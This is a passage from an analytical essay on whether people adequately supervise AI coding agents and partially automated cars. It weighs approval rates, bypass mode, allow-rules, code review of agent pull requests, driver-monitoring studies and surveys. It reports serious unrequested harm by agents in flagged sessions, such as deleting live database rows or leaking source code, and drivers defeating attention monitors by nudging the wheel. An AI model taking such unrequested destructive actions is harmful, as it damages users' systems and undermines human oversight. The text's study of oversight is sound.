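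Jellyfish defines supervision as the share of a turn during which a person is actively involved, and calls it low at 30% or less. By that measure, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Much of this difference comes from the length of the turns themselves. A user who types for two minutes is involved for half the turn if the agent then works for two minutes, but for only 2% of it if the agent works for 94. A user who watches the screen without typing also appears absent. Jellyfish can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding context, and hadn't determined which mode each session ran in.

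Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average, after subtracting deletions, while long turns with high supervision added about 1,000. At ten lines a minute, reading 11,800 lines takes almost 20 hours. Few people will do that for one turn, so any check probably consists of tests, spot checks or a review by another program.

### What a 97% approval rate implies

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving them by reflex.

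A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if the other 3% deserved refusal. Suppose two users each review 1,000 requests, 30 of which they should refuse. One reads them all and refuses exactly those 30. The other refuses 30 at random and stops about one bad request. Both approve 97%, but in the terms of Guo and colleagues, the first user has no discrimination loss and the second has nearly as much as possible.

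Users approve 97% of requests, so they must be approving some bad ones if more than 3% deserve refusal, and refusing some they could have approved if fewer do. The table shows the best possible performance at that approval rate.

| Requests that deserve refusal | Largest share of them that users could be refusing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 3% | 100% |
| 6% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 10% |

The smallest possible share is zero in every row, because all the refusals could fall on harmless requests. Without an estimate of how many requests were bad, the approval rate therefore can't show whether users reviewed requests carefully or approved them out of habit. In the February sample, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that few requests may deserve refusal for safety. But that sample included agents from other companies, and actions that Claude Code would have taken without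 asking permission. Users also refuse many requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach.

The direct way to tell the two kinds of user apart is to plant requests whose right answer is known. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which, unlike the approval rate, is evidence of inattention.

The approval rate was lower earlier in the year. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, written soon after Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, cites the company's figure of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of requests that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing. The mix of prompts will also have changed. When people tell the agent to stop asking about safe commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier,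 which would lower the approval rate, but the rate rises when people who tend to object move to another mode.

Users of the same product rejected 39% of *plans*, the outlines the agent presents before it starts work, so at least some of them don't accept everything they see. It makes sense to put more effort into reviewing plans, because a plan covers many later actions and is easier to judge than a string of shell commands. Rejecting a bad plan also prevents the commands that would have followed from it, so users have fewer to refuse later. The June study found a similar division of labour, with users making about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

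But users may reject a plan that isn't bad, because rejecting it takes little effort and lets them add a requirement they forgot to mention. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore partly reflects the different purposes of the two prompts, so it isn't a measure of how much more carefully people read plans.

### Bypass mode and standing permissions

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of users who have done either at least once.

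The 62% includes anyone who has ever made either choice, even with a single click months ago. The two choices have very different consequences. A user who told the agent to stop asking before it runs a project's tests is in the same group as one who has never seen a prompt.

The 25% figure is more useful because it describes a random session, though not a random user. Heavy users contribute more sessions, and the February data suggest that they switch off prompts more often, so the share of *people* who usually work this way may be well below 25%. But the figure may understate the share of sessions run without prompts, because it excludes sessions that switch to bypass mode partway through and all non-interactive use, in which a script starts the agent and nobody is there to answer. The June study also left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

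How much of this is over-delegation depends mainly on where the agents were running. If 60% of bypass sessions ran in containers or on projects with nothing worth protecting, 10% of interactive sessions would be candidates for over-delegation. If only 20% of bypass sessions did, the share of interactive sessions would rise to 20%. The published data don't narrow this range, and some users in the remaining sessions would have reviewed the result before it could do harm.

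Users can also weaken the prompts without switching them off, by adding an *allow-rule* that approves a type of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow the agent to run programs in languages such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. (The wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those with rules.)

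Outsiders can also study allow-rules, because some developers publish their *configuration files*, which can contain an agent's permissions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests that researchers could use these files to compare closely supervised projects with others. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

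| Permission granted in advance | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Fetch or send data with the tool *curl* | 21.3% |
| Publish changes to a shared project | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Open a shell and run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that *forbade* the agent to do something.

These settings files are meant to stay on the developer's own machine, and developers normally exclude them when they publish a project. UpGuard's sample therefore includes only people who published theirs. They may be less experienced or less careful than average, or may have published the file because the project was trivial. The sample could also make users look stricter than they are, because somebody who always starts the agent in bypass mode doesn't need allow-rules and may have an empty file.

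A few weeks later, UpGuard's press release *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) reported a share of files as a share of developers. One developer can have many files, so the two shares can differ widely, as can rates per command and per user. "Unrestricted" is also too strong for permission to delete files or use *curl*, though permission to run any Python program comes close to unrestricted access.

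These files measure how many permission prompts people have waived in advance, but not whether the agent ever used the permission. Rules stay in place until someone removes them, so they accumulate over time, much like "yes" answers to a survey question about whether someone has ever done something.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most approval prompts, using real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

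The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A language model scored each session from 0 to 10 for severity and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 corresponds to harm such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 to leaking a company's entire source code. The percentages count sessions with a severity score of at least 7. Anthropic reports that manual approval also did worse at every other severity level it tested. It doesn't give the number of sessions in each group, a margin of error or a comparison with human graders.

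Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so neither is a rate for ordinary use. Assuming no harm in unflagged sessions, 6.3% of flagged manual sessions would be about one in 16,000 of all manual sessions if the systems flagged one in 1,000, or about one in 159 if they flagged one in ten.

Even the ranking of the two modes could differ among all sessions. The table uses invented numbers of sessions with Anthropic's percentages.

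| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged, with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but causes more harm. This happens whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. They might do so if, for example, they flagged every session with a blocked command, since that would add many auto mode sessions in which nothing bad happened. There is no evidence that the flagging rates differ this much, but readers can't rule it out unless the rates are published.

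The two groups of users also differed. Auto mode was still a research preview in May and June, so its users had chosen to try something new and may have worked on different projects. The direction of that bias is hard to guess, because early adopters might know the tool better or might give it riskier work.

A "manually approved" session may also contain commands that nobody approved at the time. Allow-rules still apply in manual mode, so an agent with permission to run any Python program can do so without asking. Some of the 6.3% may reflect permissions that users granted weeks earlier and forgot. Those cases would still be evidence of over-delegation, but the remedy would be removing the rules rather than reading prompts more carefully.

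### The vendor's interest and the new default

Anthropic is the only organisation that can count prompts across all of Claude Code, and it has a commercial interest in people letting the agent run. It published the August figures in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. In the same announcement, it told customers that teams using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Evidence that people are bad at approving commands helps justify the new default.

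Anthropic's interpretation has also changed. In February it argued that experienced users who stopped approving each action were still supervising the agent, and in August it argued that users who approved each action often weren't supervising it. Both claims may be true of different users, but both support showing fewer prompts, which is a reason to keep the counts separate from the explanations. The 97%, the 39% and the 25% are simple counts that Anthropic would have little reason to invent, and the 25% is rather unflattering for a product whose safety depended on prompts. "Clicking through reflexively" is an inference, and the flagged-session comparison depends on several choices that outsiders can't examine.

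On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or the team's administrator had already fixed another setting. Counts of sessions without permission prompts from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable. Someone had usually chosen to turn the prompts off in the earlier sessions, while users in the later ones may only have kept the default.

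Suppose 30 out of 100 users always turn prompts off, 10 always keep them on, and 60 keep the default. Changing the default from on to off would raise the share working without prompts from 30% to 90%, even though nobody's attitude had changed. Anthropic had already warned in February that part of the rise from 20% to 40% could reflect users moving away from a default they disliked.

The approval rate will no longer measure the same thing either. The remaining prompts will come disproportionately from people who chose to keep them and from commands that the automated check referred to the user. Both should lower the approval rate, even if users read no more carefully than before. The rate of bypass mode use is a better candidate for comparison because users still have to choose that mode deliberately. But some people used it only to avoid the prompts, and they now have less reason to.

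Enterprise customers kept the old default at first, so comparing them with Team plans could separate the new default's effect from that of other changes. If interruptions or harmful actions changed on Team plans after 14 August but stayed flat among Enterprise customers, the new default would be the likely cause. Anthropic has the data for this comparison, but the period it can cover is limited because the company intends to change the Enterprise default too. In an October update, it also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

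### Review of the finished code

Skipping a permission prompt matters less if someone reads the code before it goes into use. Many software projects allow for this by using pull requests, which take effect only when somebody merges them. Comments and reviews on GitHub are public, so researchers can study them without getting data from an AI company. The results of the studies so far differ widely.

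| Study and comparison | What it counted | AI-written or AI-assisted | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, opened from a person's account | Merged without feedback from another person | 79% | 20% |
| Gao, opened from an agent's account | Merged without feedback from another person | 2% | 20% |
| Duma, same projects | No review by a person or an AI | 29% | 35% |
| Duma, same projects | No review by a person | 70% | 69% |
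| Agarwal, mid-2025 | Merged without human review | over 50% | about 14% |
| Agarwal, early 2026 | Merged without human review | near 14% | about 14% |

The highest figure comes from Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, who compared pull requests from the same projects over the same period. Of the 19,263 merged requests that people had made with an AI agent and opened from their own accounts, 79% had no comment or review from anyone else. The rate was highest, at 87%, for contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, which is surprising because newcomers' work normally gets the most scrutiny. Gao and colleagues suspect that most of these changes were easy but didn't test this.

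The second row shows that the share of merged requests without human feedback depends heavily on whose account opened them. When the agent opened the request from its own account, the developer who gave it the task counted as another person, and only 83 of 4,751 merged requests lacked human feedback. When the developer opened the request, the records don't show whether she read the code herself. The 79% is therefore an upper limit on the share that nobody read, and the true figure could be far lower. A measure of over-delegation should count a developer's reading of her agent's code as a check, whichever account opened the request.

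*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests got no review. Most of the agent-written requests came from projects for which the dataset had no human-written requests to compare, and 74% of the requests in those projects went unreviewed. In projects with both kinds, 71% of agent-written requests got a review, compared with 65% of human-written ones. AI did much of the reviewing for both. At least one person reviewed 30% of the agent-written requests in these projects and 31% of the human-written ones.

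In those projects, about a quarter of the human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI, such as a demand to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of those on human-written requests. A reviewer can write such an instruction with or without reading the change carefully. Many of the remaining comments are little more than a thank-you or a remark that the change looks good.

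Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed projects over time. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the 14% level for human-written ones by early 2026. They think projects were willing to merge unchecked code at first and then moved to normal review. The share may also have fallen because stricter projects adopted agents later. The comparison between agents and humans can reverse depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code.

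The number of reviews could stay stable or rise even as reviewers scrutinize the work less. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

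Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this pattern, partly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, because a reviewer who reads just as carefully would find fewer faults to comment on. They acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality over time. Their data end in July 2025, about when Agarwal found that unreviewed merges began to decline, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Reviewers could have become less thorough in the first half of 2025, and projects could have begun to require more reviews in the second half.

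Some evidence suggests that people scrutinise AI-generated code more than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more cautious or that the code had more mistakes to fix.

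Whether lighter review is a mistake depends on how often the code is faulty. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of 37,623 pull requests from five agents, found that projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. Across all five agents, code was also less likely than human code to contain signs of a security weakness (odds ratio 0.63). If 10% of human changes had such a sign, about 6.5% of agent changes would. Lower error rates reduce *p* and weaken the case for thorough review.

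These comparisons may make the agents look better than they are. People probably give them easier tasks, and a project can reverse a bad change only after someone notices it. If nobody reads the code closely, faults stay in place longer and the reversal rate is misleadingly low.

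## Monitoring of drivers who use partial automation

A car with partial automation steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Researchers can film drivers of these cars and note, moment by moment, where they look and what they do with their hands. The footage records how drivers check on the car, while a coding agent's logs don't record how users check its work. Researchers can also film the same people driving without the automation for comparison.

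The comparison has to involve the same people with and without automation because drivers differ so much. ERTICO's *Driver distraction and inattention* (2017) reports that German participants in a European study spent 1.9% of their driving time on other activities, while Polish participants spent almost 20%. Anyone who compared Germans without automation to Poles with it would find a tenfold increase in distraction, even if automation had no effect.

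### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

In September 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published two studies of this kind with MIT's AgeLab. One of them, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), analysed video of 29 people from the Boston area who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The Volvo's Pilot Assist system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is supposed to keep at least one hand on the wheel.

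Participants chose when to use Pilot Assist. Coders recorded how much time the participants spent on "visual-manual" activities, such as handling a phone, using dashboard controls, eating or grooming. The analysis covers 139 hours of highway driving at more than 25 miles per hour.

A Volvo dealership updated the cars' software twice during the project, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into three groups. Group A (10 people) drove before both updates, group B (10) between them and group C (9) after both. Group C also differed in that its members had to drive at least 100 highway miles a week and their training put more emphasis on the benefits of the system.

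| Group and period | Distracted, manual driving | Distracted, Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The IIHS press release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, that was true only in the second half of the month. Over the whole month, both groups were distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist, slightly less than in manual driving (14% for A and 12% for B). The release also reports distraction "more than 30%" of the time, but that figure is for group C alone.

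The late rise in groups A and B is based on very little driving, though it looks like growing trust, much like the rise in auto-approval among experienced users of coding agents. Group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction spread over ten people, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar activities. A couple of drivers eating for several minutes each could have produced that figure.

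Group C's percentages are more reliable because they come from 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, but they pool all the drivers' time, so they aren't quite a comparison of each driver with and without the automation. Suppose one driver is distracted 40% of the time whether or not the automation is on, and uses it for eight of his ten hours. Another is distracted 10% of the time either way, and uses it for two of her ten. Pooling their hours gives 34% distraction with automation and 16% without, though neither driver behaves differently when it is on.

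Reagan and colleagues' statistical model accounts for repeated observations of the same driver, and its estimates for group C are smaller than the raw gap. In the first two weeks, the odds of distraction were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (95% interval 1.10 to 4.58), which would raise the manual rate of 15.2% to about 29%. In the last two weeks, they were 1.34 times as high (0.69 to 2.59), which would raise the manual rate of 18.7% to about 24%. The second interval includes 1, so the result for those weeks is consistent with no effect.

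"Distracted" is also a broad category, and a driver counted as distracted for holding a phone may still be watching the road. Across all their driving, members of group C held a phone 9.0% of the time but manipulated one only 0.5% of the time.

### Cameras, easy roads and the choice to switch on

The volunteers knew they were being filmed, and most people probably behave better on camera. If they gradually forget the cameras, distraction will rise over the month even if nobody's trust in the automation changes. The manual baseline helps check this, because forgetting the cameras should affect manual driving too. In group A, distraction rose by 4.7 percentage points in manual driving and 13.1 with Pilot Assist. In group B, it fell by 3.2 points in manual driving and rose by 17.3 with Pilot Assist. Forgetting the cameras therefore can't easily explain the Pilot Assist increases in these two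 groups, though small samples might. In group C, distraction rose slightly more in manual driving (3.5 points) than with Pilot Assist (1.9).

The baseline controls less well for differences between roads. People choose when to turn the automation on, probably on easy stretches where they might also have eaten while driving manually. Reagan and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out city streets, but highways also vary.

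Drivers presumably also use adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but doesn't steer, mostly on easy roads, so it gives some idea of how much easy roads affect distraction. Group C was distracted 18.7% of the time with cruise control in the first half of the month and 17.9% in the second, much closer to manual driving than to Pilot Assist. Easy roads are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving, unless drivers saved Pilot Assist for the easiest ones.

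Drivers may also turn the automation on because they already want to do something else, such as answer a message. The camera would then record more distraction with automation, even though some of that distraction would have happened anyway. A study could measure how much distraction the automation causes by telling each driver not to use it on randomly chosen days.

The analysis also covers only limited-access highways, which carry about a third of the miles that Americans drive, so the results don't give a rate for driving in general. The participants were also unusual in that all 29 had been to college, none owned an S90 when they enrolled, and 22 had never driven with adaptive cruise control. Owners who have used a system for two years may trust it more than these newcomers, or may have a better sense of when to watch it.

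Some experiments found no loss of attention. Reagan and colleagues describe one by McDonnell, Simmons and others, in which people who had spent six weeks with a partially automated car had a higher mental workload with the automation on than off. The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety charity, interprets a similar result to mean that drivers may pay more attention to their surroundings under partial automation. These findings may be compatible with the Volvo results, because people have little reason to eat or text on a test drive with set routes, whereas on their own commute they can use any attention the automation frees up for something else.

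### What an attention warning measures

Many cars also monitor their drivers, which could in principle provide data on far more people than any filmed study. The other IIHS and AgeLab study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), tested what such data mean by following 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month.

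Tesla's Autopilot inferred attention from a torque sensor in the steering wheel, which registers a hand only if the hand turns the wheel slightly. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot didn't yet use it for this. When the sensor registered nothing for a while, a small icon and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added warning tones. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

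The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. All but 72 of the warnings ended at the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout.

Not every warning marked a lapse of attention, so this rate does not mean that drivers' attention lapsed once every three miles. Among the first-stage warnings for which the video showed the driver's hands, 52% came when at least one hand was already on the wheel. In the ten seconds before these warnings, drivers were looking at the road or mirrors about 77% of the time. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first warning appeared. The warnings also drew attention away from the road. While the icon was showing, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell to 56%, and the share spent looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%.

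A hand on the wheel doesn't prove that a driver is paying attention, since people can rest a hand there while they read. Eye direction is better evidence, but it was missing most often for the most serious events. Because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems, coders couldn't tell where the driver was looking in 32% of first-stage warnings, 58% of escalated warnings and 11 of the 16 lockouts.

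The absence of a warning is just as hard to interpret. Drivers could prevent or clear Autopilot's warnings by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk, none of which requires looking at the road. A driver who nudged the wheel often enough while watching a film would never see a warning. In 3% of warnings, drivers nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

The drivers learned the timing quickly. Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, while first-stage warnings rose by 26%, from 262 to 331. In the periods around those first-stage warnings, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner once a warning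 had stopped. A company that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that its customers had become much more attentive.

These periods are a small and unusual sample of the driving. Mueller and colleagues coded behaviour from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it, a total of at most 25 hours. The 12,161 miles driven would take about 200 hours at an average of 60 miles per hour. The data don't show what the drivers did during the other seven eighths of that time. They may have been more attentive, or just better at nudging the wheel to avoid a warning.

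The number of warnings also depends on the car's software. The cars ran 12 versions of Tesla's operating system during the study, and Tesla's updates sometimes change Autopilot. If an update made the sensor more sensitive to a resting hand, warnings per mile would fall even if drivers behaved the same way. If Tesla switched from the torque sensor to the camera, warning rates before and after the switch would not be comparable.

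### One driver with twelve lockouts

The 14 drivers in the Tesla study averaged 1.1 lockouts each, but one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three others had four between them, and the remaining ten had none. Without the driver who had 12, the average falls to 0.3.

The trend over time has the same weakness. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that the penalty deters misuse. The other three drivers had only four lockouts in total, so at least five of the first week's nine came from the driver who had 12. Much of the decline could be that driver learning how long Autopilot would wait.

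First-stage warnings were probably concentrated among a few drivers too. The average was 276 per driver, with a standard deviation of 381. Since counts can't be negative, a spread that wide means a few drivers had very high totals.

A small sample may miss such a driver. If one driver in 14 behaves like this, a study of 14 random drivers will include none of them about 35% of the time, or (13/14)^14. An identical study could easily have reported only a handful of lockouts, and its readers would have thought Autopilot misuse was rare. How common lockouts appear also depends on the unit used. Four of the 14 drivers (29%) had a lockout, but only 0.4% of warnings led to one, and lockouts occurred about once every 760 miles.

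### Larger samples and owners' accounts

A newer study with more drivers, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), combined four sets of video from everyday driving, including drivers with and without experience of partial automation. Drivers did other things more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the automation was on than when it was available but off. This agrees with the results from the second half of the month in the Volvo study. Comparing driving with the automation on and off is also more useful than comparing different cars, though drivers still chose when to turn it on.

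AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) announced a project with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. They planned to analyse more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, partly to find out whether people turn the automation on because they are planning to do something distracting or are getting sleepy. With that many drivers, one or two heavy offenders would also affect the results much less.

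Surveys can reach even more owners, but they don't directly measure how people drive. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports on an IIHS survey of 600 regular users. In it, 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating the car as self-driving. These are shares of people, not of driving time, and someone can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without doing it often. Part of the gap between systems may also reflect differences in the products, because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving in some conditions, which an owner might reasonably call self-driving.

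In the same survey, around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not reactivate, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Some of them had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout. The 40% covers the users' whole time with the system, so it can't be compared with the four out of 14 drivers whom Mueller observed for a month.

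Owners can also be wrong about how their own systems work. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,260 regular users watched a video of a driver steering gently within the lane and said how their own car would respond. Respondents tended to think that their system would keep helping to steer, including owners of Tesla and General Motors systems, which stop helping when the driver steers. The design still seemed to affect their answers about risky situations. When the video showed a trailer weaving in the next lane, owners of systems that tolerate manual steering were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These answers are stated intentions, and checking whether drivers act on them would require a camera.

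### When looking away is over-delegation

None of these studies measures over-delegation directly, because a driver can sometimes look away from the road and still monitor the car well enough. Whether a particular glance away is over-delegation depends partly on how often the automation needs help.

AAA Oregon/Idaho's *AAA finds this Active Driving Assistance System can have trouble* reports that engineers testing such systems in traffic recorded a "notable" event every 9.1 minutes on average. At that rate, the chance that one begins during a five-second glance at a phone is about 0.9%. If one event in 1,000 would become a $20,000 crash that a watchful driver would prevent, the glance costs 0.009 × 0.001 × $20,000, or about 18 cents, on average. If only one event in 10,000 would become a crash, the cost is under 2 cents. Reading a message might be worth an amount between these two costs to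 the driver, in which case the glance would be worthwhile only at the lower crash rate. The test took place at an average of about 21 miles per hour, so it is weak evidence about open highways, where events may be rarer and crashes worse.

More distraction with the automation on doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Reagan and colleagues point out that a distracted driver should be safer in a car that can steer and brake than in one that can't, other things being equal, though nobody has demonstrated this. If automation doubled the time people spent distracted, as the raw figures for group C suggest, but halved the risk of each distracted minute, the total risk from distraction wouldn't change. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey acknowledged that partial automation can have a safety benefit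 but worried that it will enable distraction. Crash data should show which effect is larger.

### Crash counts without mileage

Manufacturers in the United States must report certain crashes of cars with partial automation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The published counts don't show how dangerous the systems are because, as NHTSA explains, it doesn't adjust them for the number of cars on the road or the miles they travel. The manufacturers hold that information and don't currently report it to the agency.

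The numerator is also uneven, because some cars automatically transmit data about a crash while others record very little. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it. The table uses two invented manufacturers.

| | Manufacturer X | Manufacturer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with automation on | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Crashes | 100 | 40 |
| Share the manufacturer learns of | 90% | 25% |
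| Reported crashes | 90 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per billion miles | 90 | 50 |
| Actual crashes per billion miles | 100 | 200 |

X's true crash rate is half of Y's, but X appears nine times as dangerous by crash count and nearly twice as dangerous per mile. Adjusting for mileage alone would therefore not be enough, because a manufacturer that collects better data would still look worse.

Trends in the counts are also hard to interpret. NHTSA notes that several reports may describe the same crash and that it can't always match them. Under the amended rules that NHTSA described in May 2026, a second company no longer has to report a crash unless it has different information. That should reduce duplicates, so the number of reports could fall even if the number of crashes doesn't.

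Better denominators are feasible. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, analysed mileage for individual vehicles from several manufacturers, and its results on driver assistance were consistent with earlier studies. IIHS asked NHTSA in 2026 to require standardised mileage reports. But a car's total mileage includes the miles its owner drives unaided. In the Volvo study, group A had Pilot Assist on for about 7% of its highway time and group C for about 35%, so cars with identical mileage can differ greatly in exposure to automation. People also use these systems mostly on highways, which have the lowest rate of fatal crashes, so a fair comparison requires data on manual miles driven on highways.

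Even a proper crash rate wouldn't show how often the driver had stopped watching the road. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps, for crashes in general rather than those involving automation. The apps recorded phone use in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. Police recorded it in less than 1% of the same crashes, so they detected about one in seven cases or fewer. The app figures overstate distraction because they include phones unlocked only for navigation. But these drivers had volunteered to be monitored, so people without the app may well use their phones more.

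## Surveys and chat logs on whether people check AI output

Most people who use AI at work aren't filmed and don't use an agent that logs their approvals. Researchers can instead survey them about whether they check AI output, or read their chatbot conversations. Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace, such as a phone call to a colleague, but they rely on people's memory and honesty. Chat logs don't, but they show only what people did inside the chat.

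### Two opposite headlines from one survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from KPMG. The survey asked employees who use AI how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Of those who answered, 24% chose "rarely" and 42% chose "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The executive summary combines these groups and reports that two in three employees rely on AI output without evaluating it, which sounds like a regular habit.

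When another question asked how often they "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it", 56% of employees answered "most of the time" or "always". Someone citing the survey could therefore truthfully say either that most of these workers have used AI output without evaluating it or that most of them usually verify it.

The two percentages add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the workers belong to both groups. Someone who verifies nine outputs in ten, for example, belongs to both. The answers also agree fairly well if both scales are cut at "sometimes". 42% at least sometimes rely on AI without evaluating it, and 44% verify it no more often than sometimes. These may not be the same people, but the similarity suggests that the headlines conflict because of where the report drew the line on each scale.

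Neither question measures the share of *uses* that went unchecked, because "rarely" and "often" mean different things to different people. Suppose the 24% who answered "rarely" skip the evaluation in 5% of their uses and the 42% skip it in 30% of theirs. If everyone uses AI equally often, about 14% of uses go unevaluated (0.24 × 0.05 + 0.42 × 0.30). If the 42% skip it in 60% of their uses, the share rises to about 26%, still far below 66%.

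The question also didn't separate high-stakes tasks from low-stakes ones. A worker who accepts an AI-suggested title for an internal meeting has relied on AI output without evaluating it, and was probably right to. The answers are also getting old, since the survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). AI systems have changed a lot since then, and the tasks people give them probably have too.

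Australian employees appeared somewhat more careful, with 57% saying they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025). In the same survey, 59% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. If both questions went to the same people, at least a few made mistakes even though they said they had always evaluated the output. A mistake reported in a survey therefore does not prove that the person skipped a check, and neither does a mistake in a court filing.

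### Developers who approve actions without close review

Asking about a specific act leaves less room for interpretation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they had approved each of seven types of coding-agent action without close review. To help with recall, they told the developers to think about the past month or their most recent typical month of work. 64% of developers (130) answered "often" or "very often" for at least one of the seven types.

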